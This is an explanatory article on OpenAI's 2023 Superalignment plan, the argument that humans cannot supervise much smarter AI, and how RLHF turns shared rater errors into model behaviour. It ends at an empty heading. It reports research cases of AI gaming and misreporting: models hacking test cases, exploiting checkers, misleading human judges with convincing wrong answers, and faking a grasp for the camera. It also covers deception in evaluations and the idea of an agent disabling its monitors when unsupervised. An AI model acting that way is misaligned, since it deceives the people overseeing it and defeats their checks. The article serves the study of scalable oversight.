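# OpenAI's 2023 argument that people cannot supervise AI smarter than themselves, and its plan for an automated alignment researcher

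## The July 2023 announcement and its background

Superalignment was a research programme at OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, on how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Jan Leike, then the company's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, announced it on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*. Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend. OpenAI set up a new team under the two men, committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, and aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

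OpenAI's alignment methods in 2023 relied on people to judge a system's outputs, and used those judgements to train or correct the system. Leike and Sutskever wrote that people would not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, so the methods would not scale to such systems. They proposed to first build and align an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would do most alignment research about as well as a human researcher. OpenAI would then run it on vast amounts of computing power and use it to align stronger systems, one generation after another.

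### The promises and their terms

Leike and Sutskever asked how people can ensure that AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. They called such systems superintelligence. OpenAI's mission statement refers instead to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Six weeks before the announcement, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sutskever and two fellow founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Leike pictured a system that thinks faster than people do, runs in many copies at once and collaborates with those copies.

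Leike and Sutskever explain in footnote A of the announcement that they chose the word "superintelligence" to stress a much higher level of capability. Because they were very unsure how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, they aimed for the more difficult target. They thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". The term was fairly new for the company. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), a commentary from that May, counted only two uses of it on OpenAI's official blog in eight years, both in 2023. The founders' post in May dealt mainly with coordination between AI developers and with an international inspection agency. It called the technical side of making a superintelligence safe an open research question, which the new team was to work on.

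OpenAI's promise of computing power (compute) caused some confusion. Leike and Sutskever wrote that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "we've secured to date over the next four years", and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported this as a fifth of all the infrastructure OpenAI would have in those four years. In Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the figure covered only the hardware OpenAI could use in July 2023 and what it had already ordered. Since AI companies keep buying more chips, a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the total every year. Rob Wiblin raised a sceptical listener's worry about this when he interviewed Leike for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Leike replied that the commitment should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, and that it was well over three times as large. He added that OpenAI had set the compute aside for the problem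 and not for one team, so another group might use much of it to scale up a method his own group had developed. He told Filan that OpenAI chose 20% because the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, and small enough to let it keep training leading models.

The four-year goal, which ran to mid-2027, was a compromise too. Leike did not claim to know when superintelligence would come. He wanted an ambitious deadline that the team could conceivably meet and that would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. He hoped to know after two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have mostly finished building it after three. If AI models were still too weak to do research by then, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. Leike and Sutskever wrote in a further footnote that solving the problem also meant convincing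 the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that it was solved.

Leike said the team had about 20 people in July 2023 and would have perhaps 30 by the end of the year. He thought it unlikely to pass a hundred within the four years, because the plan was to grow by adding automated researchers. OpenAI's older alignment team had a "practical" side, which worked on the company's most capable models at the time, and a "scalable" side, which worked on alignment problems that had not yet appeared. The scalable side became Superalignment, a name that Leike said was meant to mark this focus on future systems. After ChatGPT's success, the practical work spread to other parts of the company and, by Leike's estimate, came to occupy more than a hundred people. Other teams remained responsible for misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of existing products. The Superalignment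 team's task also did not include the question of whose values an AI system should follow, although Leike thought that the future would not go well without an answer to it.

### Language models and human feedback

In 2023, OpenAI was aligning language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A company builds one by running a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changing them to improve the predictions. GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which much of this work started, has 175 billion parameters.

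A model that predicts text well does not necessarily do what a user asks. Leike gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because the model was guessing what might follow such a sentence on a random web page. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that predicting web text is a different objective from following instructions helpfully and safely, and calls the first objective "misaligned".

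Their answer was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 requests.
2. The model produced several answers to each of some 33,000 requests, and the contractors ranked the answers from better to worse. From these rankings the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.
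3. The first model then answered about 31,000 further requests. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusted the first model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

In the third step, the reward model does all the rating in place of the contractors, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a much larger amount of training. Researchers can also repeat the process by collecting new rankings of the improved model's outputs and training a new reward model on them.

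OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text the user supplies, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. It answered the Moon landing question by saying that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to the earth "so we could all see them".

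In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI called RLHF the core technique behind InstructGPT and reported that it took less than 2% of the compute and data used in the original training. For that reason, OpenAI thought the method taught the model little that was new and mostly "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out. OpenAI said it also relied on human preferences because good behaviour in a conversation is complex and partly subjective, and no simple automatic measure captures it. The procedure ties the model to the preferences of the contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and the company acknowledged that these might not match the preferences of any wider group.

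OpenAI used the same procedure to train ChatGPT, which it released at the end of 2022. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) reported that the chatbot was often long-winded, partly because the trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. It also sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers, which OpenAI found hard to fix because the reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to check against. The method still worked well enough to become standard. Leike told Wiblin that this was because people could look at what the system was doing and tell whether it was good, since most of ChatGPT's tasks were not very complex.

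### What changed after August 2022

Very little of the July 2023 argument was new to OpenAI. On 24 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Leike and his colleagues John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu had published OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. They wrote that RLHF has a fundamental limitation because it assumes that people can accurately evaluate the tasks AI systems are doing. People were "pretty good at this" in 2022, but more capable models would take on work that is much harder to judge, such as finding all the flaws in a large codebase or a scientific paper. A model might then learn to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. The three did not expect RLHF to be enough for AGI, though they wanted to keep it as a building block.

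The post also sets out OpenAI's plan, which has three lines of work: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate other AI systems, and training them to do alignment research. Under the third, OpenAI planned to build and align a system that could make "faster and better alignment research progress than humans can", and eventually hand almost all of the mental labour to such systems. People would increasingly review research and do less of it themselves. OpenAI expected this to require only fairly narrow systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields, and thought these would be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people.

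The two posts differ most in how much new science they call for. In 2022 Leike, Schulman and Wu believed that "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas" OpenAI could likely align systems well enough to advance alignment research substantially. In February 2023 the company wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it would need new alignment techniques as its models became more powerful, and tests to show when its current ones were failing. In July Leike and Sutskever asked for "new scientific and technical breakthroughs".

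This is probably a smaller shift than the wording suggests. The sentence from 2022 is about the helper, a system good enough to assist with research, while the call for breakthroughs is about superintelligence. In 2022 OpenAI already knew of no solution that would scale indefinitely and thought one would likely be very difficult to find. Leike also doesn't seem to have changed his mind much about the helper. He told Filan in July 2023 that the techniques his team was pursuing for a roughly human-level researcher were steps or continuations of RLHF. He expected a real solution for superintelligence to look quite different, perhaps with mathematical guarantees, and said that neither he nor anyone else knew what it would be. In 2023 OpenAI set a date for this harder goal, which it had written less about in 2022.

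The plan also grew. In 2022 OpenAI admitted that its approach gave too little weight to robustness and interpretability research, and that it was "currently underinvested" in both. Robustness research tries to make a system behave as intended even on unusual or hostile inputs, while interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal computations. The July plan explicitly included both. After training the automated researcher, the team was to validate it, meaning to test whether it was really aligned, by automating the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious internals. OpenAI had taken a first step in May 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations of what single units in another language model respond to. OpenAI presented this as part of the third line of work from 2022, automating alignment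 research. Leike conceded that the explanations were in general not very good, but the team could produce them for every unit in a model and measure their quality automatically.

The July plan also included two items with no counterpart in the three lines of work from 2022. The team would study how a model applies what it learned under supervision to tasks that nobody can supervise, and it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

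Leike and Sutskever acknowledged that success was not guaranteed, but they did not repeat a warning that Leike, Schulman and Wu had listed among the limitations of their approach. The warning was that the least capable models able to help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", in which case OpenAI would get little help from its own systems.

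## The argument, premise by premise

OpenAI gave its reason for starting the team in two sentences of the announcement. As premises and a conclusion, they read:

1. Current techniques for aligning AI, such as RLHF, rely on people's ability to supervise AI.
2. People "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us".
3. Therefore, current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence.

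The first premise describes how RLHF works. The second is a forecast, and most of the argument depends on it. The conclusion covers only the techniques that existed in 2023. It leaves open whether a superintelligence could be aligned in another way, and Leike and Sutskever believed it could.

### How supervision could fail

In two long interviews in the summer of 2023, Leike described three different problems with supervision.

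One reason supervision would fail is that the work becomes too complex for people to judge, as OpenAI had already warned in 2022. Leike told 80,000 Hours that some fake research had gone unnoticed for decades despite peer review. More careful raters would help only up to a point. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a review from the same month as the announcement, classes mistakes from a lack of time, attention or care as tractable. It classes poor judgement of difficult tasks as fundamental, because people can give bad feedback even with perfect information and plenty of time.

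There may also be too much work for people to review. Leike imagined automated researchers doing the work of millions of people, and told Filan that nobody could read all of it and give detailed feedback. This is probably the easiest of the three problems to manage, because people can check a random sample and let a reward model score the rest. But a sample can easily miss rare events. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that a limited amount of expensive oversight will likely prevent harm in the average case, but may not prevent rare failures that do significant harm.

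Finally, a system could exploit what its judges miss, because training favours whatever gets past them. Suppose that people train a model to write code and mark it down for every bug they find. Leike pointed out that the model also learns from this feedback "exactly what kind of bugs we spot and we miss". The trainers want it to learn not to write bugs, but the rule "don't write bugs that humans find" fits the feedback equally well. A model that had learned this rule could leave a security hole where it expects nobody to look. In its newsletter that July, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, made the more general point that a superintelligent system might deceive or manipulate its supervisors into rewarding it.

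Leike expected supervision to get worse over time because "humans don't scale with AI progress". Developers improve a model with more computing power, more data and better algorithms, none of which makes the raters better at judging. Even if people judge today's systems well, their advantage shrinks with each generation. Leike's answer was to give the raters AI assistants. The premise that people cannot supervise AI smarter than themselves must therefore refer to people without such help, because otherwise it would rule out a large part of OpenAI's own plan.

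### The unstated premises

The conclusion does not yet follow, because a technique can rely on supervision and still work when the supervision is somewhat unreliable. The argument needs three further assumptions: that an AI's work gets harder to judge as the AI becomes more capable, that developers have no signal except human judgement, and that flawed supervision produces flawed behaviour.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of work that is hard to judge because it is extremely technical (machine code), highly complex (corporate networks and folded proteins) or has delayed effects (the release of a new gene into an ecosystem). But the paper also assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, with known methods, a computer can take exponentially long to find a round trip that visits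 every point in a network exactly once, yet it can check a proposed trip quickly. The paper names yes-or-no questions as an exception, since a bare "yes" is no easier to check than to produce. Asking the system to explain its answer makes evaluation the easier task again.

If checking is easier than doing, people can supervise systems somewhat more capable than themselves, but not necessarily systems of any capability. How much more capable depends on the task. A strong chess program is no harder to evaluate than a weak one because, as Leike said, everyone knows who won at the end of the game. A scientific theory or a large piece of software has no such clear final result to check.

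Developers in 2023 already had some signals besides human supervision. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program, and later events show whether a forecast was right. *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on AI safety benchmarks, collects arguments for and against research on scalable oversight, which is the supervision of systems that people cannot judge well alone. One argument against is that AI forecasting systems do not depend on human-level supervision, and so could easily become superhuman at predicting what other AI systems might do. The paper labels the arguments on both sides "dubious".

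These signals measure success at a task somebody could define exactly, but that task may not be what the user wanted. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that reinforcement learning had become a much bigger part of AI development since 2022. He reported that an early model trained heavily in this way, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, "loves hacking test cases", meaning it gets code past the tests without properly doing the task. OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations.

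AI judges are another possible signal. In 2025 Google DeepMind described them as a rapidly spreading way to cover far more cases than people can, but warned that cheap judges are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee. Someone also has to establish that the judge is right. The assumption that only human judgement will do is therefore false for many measurable skills, but it still looks roughly right for judging whether a system does what people intend.

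The link from flawed supervision to flawed behaviour is the least certain of the three. Leike himself gave a reason to doubt it, which is that RLHF worked even though its supervision was clearly flawed. RLHF rewards what the rater believes, so a rater with a false belief trains the model to repeat it. If the model has learned a fact about biology that the rater doesn't know, RLHF can train it to leave that fact out. Leike said that few facts are known equally well to both, so it was "kind of crazy that RLHF works as well as it does".

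Wiblin asked Leike about a harder case, in which trainers catch a model lying nine times out of ten and reward the tenth lie by mistake. Some people expect the model to acquire a general aversion to lying, as most humans would. Others expect it to learn to lie skillfully whenever it can get away with it. Leike said that nobody knew, and that researchers should find out by experiment. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) soon reported a related experiment, in which strong models usually outperformed the weaker models that had supervised them.

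Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but when raters share a bias, as ChatGPT's trainers did in preferring long answers, the model learns it. The problem would be severe if a model exploited its judges' blind spots, because its errors would be concentrated where nobody corrects them.

The March 2026 essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* observes that models have so far become more aligned on multiple measures as they became more capable, including how well they comply with their developers' specifications. It adds that this improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes. The trend is evidence against a steady decline in alignment, but it cannot refute OpenAI's argument, which predicts failure above some unspecified level of capability.

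### "Reliably" and "much smarter"

"Reliably" has to mean accurately enough that training still produces the intended behaviour. If it meant "without mistakes", people could not reliably supervise ChatGPT either, and RLHF would have failed from the start. The accuracy needed depends on how much harm an error would do. Raters who miss one error in a hundred may be good enough to train a chatbot that suggests recipes, but not if the error they miss is a back door in a bank's software.

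For the conclusion to follow, "much smarter" must mean so capable that people can no longer tell good work from bad on the tasks that matter, or no longer notice when the system is misleading them. Being better than people at some things is not enough. Leike noted that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, remembered facts much better than people and spoke more languages than any human, but could not do arithmetic properly. The claim that people cannot supervise a system as capable as the argument requires is true almost by definition. Two questions remain in dispute: whether anyone will build such a system, and how far beyond human ability an AI can go before human judgement fails. Leike and Sutskever did not estimate how far.

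The argument does not show that RLHF fails at human level, since managers and peer reviewers routinely judge the work of people about as able as they are. Leike nevertheless did not expect RLHF to be enough for the automated researcher, which was to be roughly human-level. In a comment on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of the plan, *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), he wrote that he was not claiming RLHF would suffice. He doubted it because research is difficult to evaluate even when a person has written it, and because many copies of a human-level system would produce more than people could read.

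### Footnote B

In a footnote to the sentence about supervision, Leike and Sutskever named two other assumptions that "could also break down in the future": that models generalise favourably once people use them, and that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. Either assumption could fail even if people judged every training example correctly.

Generalisation is how a model applies what it learned in training to new cases. Trainers judge only a small part of what a model will ever do, and they have to trust that it behaves the same way in the rest. That trust is reasonable when the unjudged cases come from the same pool as the judged ones. Leike told Filan that he had originally planned to rely on generalisation only in this situation, because neural networks generalise less well outside it and researchers don't understand well what happens there.

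Leike had examples of training that carried over to new settings and training that did not. OpenAI trained InstructGPT almost entirely on English, and the model still followed instructions in German, although it sometimes wrote a requested summary in English. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to refuse to help with crimes, but users found that it would often help if they asked it to play a role. Leike didn't know why following instructions had carried over and refusing had not.

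Generalisation could also weaken the main argument. If developers could get a model to carry the intended behaviour over from easy tasks to hard ones, people would not have to judge the hard tasks. The announcement therefore presents generalisation as a line of research as well as a danger, which it mentions in the footnote.

The assumption about undermining supervision matters because trainers see only what a model does while they are watching. Leike wanted to distinguish a system that truly wants to help from one that pretends to, and said that "both of these systems look exactly the same when we're looking". Better raters would not solve this, since the behaviour they see is good. He and his colleagues had already described a version of the problem in 2018, which they called "absent supervisor". An agent may have an incentive to cheat when nobody supervises it, and to disable the systems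 that monitor it.

### Where the idea came from

OpenAI's argument grew out of an older concern that people can't judge an AI's behaviour often enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used "scalable oversight" for cases where a designer knows the right objective, or can ask a person about it, but can't practically check behaviour against it often. Its example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. The staff can say whether they have lost anything, but the robot can't ask them about every object.

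In this example, the staff know the right answer, but the robot has to learn from few answers. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested experiments in which an agent sees its reward on only a random tenth of its attempts. The agent would have to find for itself signs of success that are easier to observe, as the robot might by checking for visible dirt. The researchers came closer to the later worry when they discussed agents that learn by trying things out. Such an agent might take too many actions for people to check, or act too fast for people to judge. They said little about superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative.

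By 2018 some of the same people were asking whether humans could judge the work. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wrote that human feedback fails "if the task is too complicated for a human to directly evaluate". They proposed building a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier parts of it.

A month later Leike, then at DeepMind, and his colleagues described a related method called recursive reward modelling. Developers train an agent on a task that people can judge, use it to help people judge a somewhat harder task, train the next agent on those judgements, and repeat. One example was an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, while a second agent helps people review the result. This is a recognisable early version of the automated alignment researcher. Leike and colleagues left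 open whether one agent's small mistakes would grow into larger mistakes in the next.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" also shifted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, without mentioning cost. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, says oversight is hard both because frequent checks are expensive and because AI behaviour is complex.

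By the spring of 2023 the argument was common enough that Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI later listed as a contributor to the announcement, could present it as settled. He wrote in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* that humans "won't be able to reliably supervise superhuman models", and that everyone working on RLHF acknowledged the problem.

### Reactions in July 2023

Even people who disliked OpenAI's plan accepted this part of the post. Mowshowitz was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the automated researcher, but gave the introduction and its framing of the problem an A+. He was particularly pleased that OpenAI wrote that current techniques will not scale, rather than that they might not. He thought footnote B was too cautious and would have said that the other assumptions will also break down.

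Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on Twitter that one cannot just "solve the AI alignment problem", let alone in four years. He argued that nobody had solved the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets in that sense either, and that engineers make them reliable through continuous refinement.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, strongly agreed that there is no single alignment problem to solve once and for all. She contrasted alignment with P versus NP, a mathematical question that one proof would settle, and said that avoiding catastrophe would take continuous work on both engineering and policy. In her view, alignment is only one part of that work, because an AI system that tries its best to do what its designers intended could still cause a catastrophe if the designers, or people who stole it, used it to do harm. But Cotra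 also thought that progress could be "scary fast", and that "we might not have the luxury of taking it step by step", so she supported trying to solve problems in advance, despite the difficulty.

The Center for AI Safety raised a similar caveat in its newsletter, saying that alignment may be a "wicked problem" that needs varied measures and constant vigilance. Leike made a similar point in 2026, when he told Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that a solvable problem is not the same as a solved one, and that people have to keep doing the work.

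LeCun's objection applies to the word "solve" and to the four-year deadline. It does not refute either of OpenAI's premises, since a person can regard safety as a continuous process and still expect RLHF to stop working at some point. OpenAI's own plan was also iterative. The comparison with turbojets has a more serious problem. Engineers can refine an engine because they can see when it has failed, but if people cannot tell good work from bad, they may not notice an AI system's failures in time to correct them.

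## How mistaken human judgements shape a model

OpenAI assumes in its argument that flawed supervision produces flawed behaviour. The mathematics of RLHF shows why mistakes that raters share are more likely to do this than random ones, and how a shared mistake can become far more common in the model's outputs than it was in the ratings.

### From comparisons to behaviour

RLHF usually starts from comparisons, because people find it easier to choose between two things consistently than to score them consistently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game and asked which was better. A typical comparison took three to five seconds. With a language model, raters compare two answers to the same request.

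The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and training adjusts these numbers until the differences between them predict the raters' choices. The predicted probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, which approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. Turned round, the formula gives the reward gap as the natural logarithm of the odds:

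r(A) − r(B) = ln(P(A preferred to B) / P(B preferred to A))

If raters choose A three times as often as B, the gap between the two rewards settles near ln 3, or about 1.1. This gap reflects how often raters prefer A, which need not match how much better A is. The 2023 review by Stephen Casper and his colleagues, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Option A is worth 1 and option B is worth 10, but raters overlook B's value 60% of the time and judge it worthless. They prefer A in 60% of comparisons, so A gets the higher reward.

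The last step trains the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, because without one the model often drifts into nonsense that the reward model happens to score highly. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A small β lets the reward change the model a lot. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study how errors grow (their β is the inverse of the one here):

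new probability of an answer = original probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Real training only approximates this solution. Since Z is the same for every answer to a request, it cancels out when one compares two answers, and the two steps combine into a simple rule:

new odds of A against B = original odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Suppose a request has two likely answers, one sound and one with a hidden flaw, and the original model gives each half the time. Judges prefer the flawed answer in 70% of comparisons, perhaps because it sounds more confident. The odds of their preferring it are 7 to 3, so its reward is higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With β = 0.25, tuning raises the odds that the model gives the flawed answer to (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1. The model now gives that answer about 97% of the time, although judges preferred it in only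 70% of comparisons.

The same rule gives the share of flawed answers for other values, again from an even start:

| Judgements that favour the flawed answer | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 54% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 97% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the judges' split exactly. With a lighter penalty, it favours the majority's choice more strongly than the judges did. Developers can also leave the model unchanged, draw several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. In the example, picking the best of five returns the flawed answer unless all five are sound, so it again appears about 97% of the time. The size of the majority doesn't matter with this method, because a 51% preference is enough to give the flawed answer the highest reward.

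The result also depends on how often the original model gives the flawed answer. If it does so once in a thousand times, tuning with β = 0.25 and the same judges raises this to about 3%. Shapira and colleagues find that the effect almost vanishes when the original model is confident of the right answer, because tuning amplifies an existing tendency rather than creating one. But developers often repeat the procedure. A second round that starts from the tuned model, with judges who make the same mistake, would raise the 3% to about 47%.

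### Random and shared mistakes

If the judges prefer the sound answer 70% of the time and the other 30% are slips, such as misreadings, the same calculation gives odds of 30 to 1 in favour of the sound answer. The tuned model is then right 97% of the time, so RLHF can produce a model that is more reliable than its judges. This may partly explain why RLHF works better than Leike expected.

Random errors make the reward gap smaller, but they do not reverse it as long as most judgements are right. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make some errors even when one clip is obviously better. Collecting more comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the gap, which helps when errors are random. If raters share a mistake, more comparisons only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap.

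Experiments confirm that training can work well despite random errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model whose training data contained 25% random labels scored 0.804 on a standard test, against 0.843 with clean data. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of training in which a program or another AI model checks the answers instead of a person. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. But a different model collapsed when the researchers reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions.

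Mistakes that a model can trigger did much more damage. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. In another study, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning would follow. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Their evidence concerns automatic checkers, and a human rater would probably not approve such an empty answer. But the mechanism requires only that a judge reliably reward something the model can produce.

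Adding more judges does not help much if they all make the same errors. One study in the review found that nine leading AI models, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

Leike's distinction, in speaking to 80,000 Hours, between avoiding mistakes and avoiding mistakes that people find concerns shared errors of this kind. Under the formula, if raters miss a flaw and the flawed answer otherwise looks just like the sound one, the two get equal rewards and tuning leaves their relative odds unchanged. Tuning makes the flaw more common relative to sound answers only if the flaw comes with something raters like, such as a confident tone.

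Even a hidden flaw that has no effect on ratings can become more common. Suppose a third of a model's answers are sound, a third are visibly flawed and a third are flawed in a way nobody notices. Training removes the visibly flawed answers, and the other two groups each grow to about half. The model makes fewer mistakes than before, but nearly all the remaining ones are invisible to its raters. If developers then ask the same raters to inspect the model, the raters will find almost nothing wrong.

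### A hand that only appeared to grasp

The 2017 experiments taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a rater less than an hour. They also produced an early example of mistaken judgements shaping a model. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that accompanied the paper, describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects. The raters watched flat video and could not judge depth well, so the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

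A system of this type begins by moving at random. Some of the movements happen to look right on the screen, and the rewards make them more frequent, so the robot did not need to know that anyone was watching. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the image to help the raters estimate depth. It illustrated the failure with a short animation but published no figures on how often it occurred.

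A failure in the same paper's game experiments had a different cause. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, producing endless volleys. The reward model had never received feedback on such play and scored it wrongly. Gathering new comparisons during training corrects this kind of error, because anyone watching would see that the system wasn't trying to score. It would not have helped with the robot hand, since the raters would have approved the false grasp again.

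### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the same thing happens with language models and real human judges, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, another model wrote a program to solve a problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters, which was small for the time.

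The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which human judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

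They then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and gave them three minutes per answer. They also hired 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs and gave them ten minutes per program. The students could run the programs and write their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
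|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewards from judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, rewards from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In one of the reading versions, the judges did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort. Wen and colleagues found that the tuned reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed every test the judges wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models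 improved at the tasks and misled the judges far less often.

A re-examination has considerably weakened what looked like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to deceive people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code of the reading experiment. The reward model had scored answers without the passage they were about, so it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and could only reward arguments that sounded good. The model in training had received passages cut to about 480 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases.

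Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but unlike in the original setup, its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on the model or instructions as well as on the missing text. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retrain the programming model, but they found that the original setup cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

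Wen and his colleagues replied that the flaws were deliberate, because human judges often lack the time to check a long text. That fairly describes many real judges, but the paper had presented its setup as standard, and a developer would normally try to avoid training a model on questions it cannot answer. The flaws affect the programming result less, though that result is based on ten students and barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

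The findings are still relevant to OpenAI's argument because the reward model without the passage is an extreme case of a judge that cannot evaluate the work, as OpenAI expects people to be with a superintelligence. Training against that judge produced persuasive answers that were no more often correct, and real people found the wrong ones harder to reject. When the judge had the text, RLHF worked as intended. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the outcome depends on what the judge can check, but they do little to show that RLHF usually teaches models to mislead.

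### The flattering GPT-4o update

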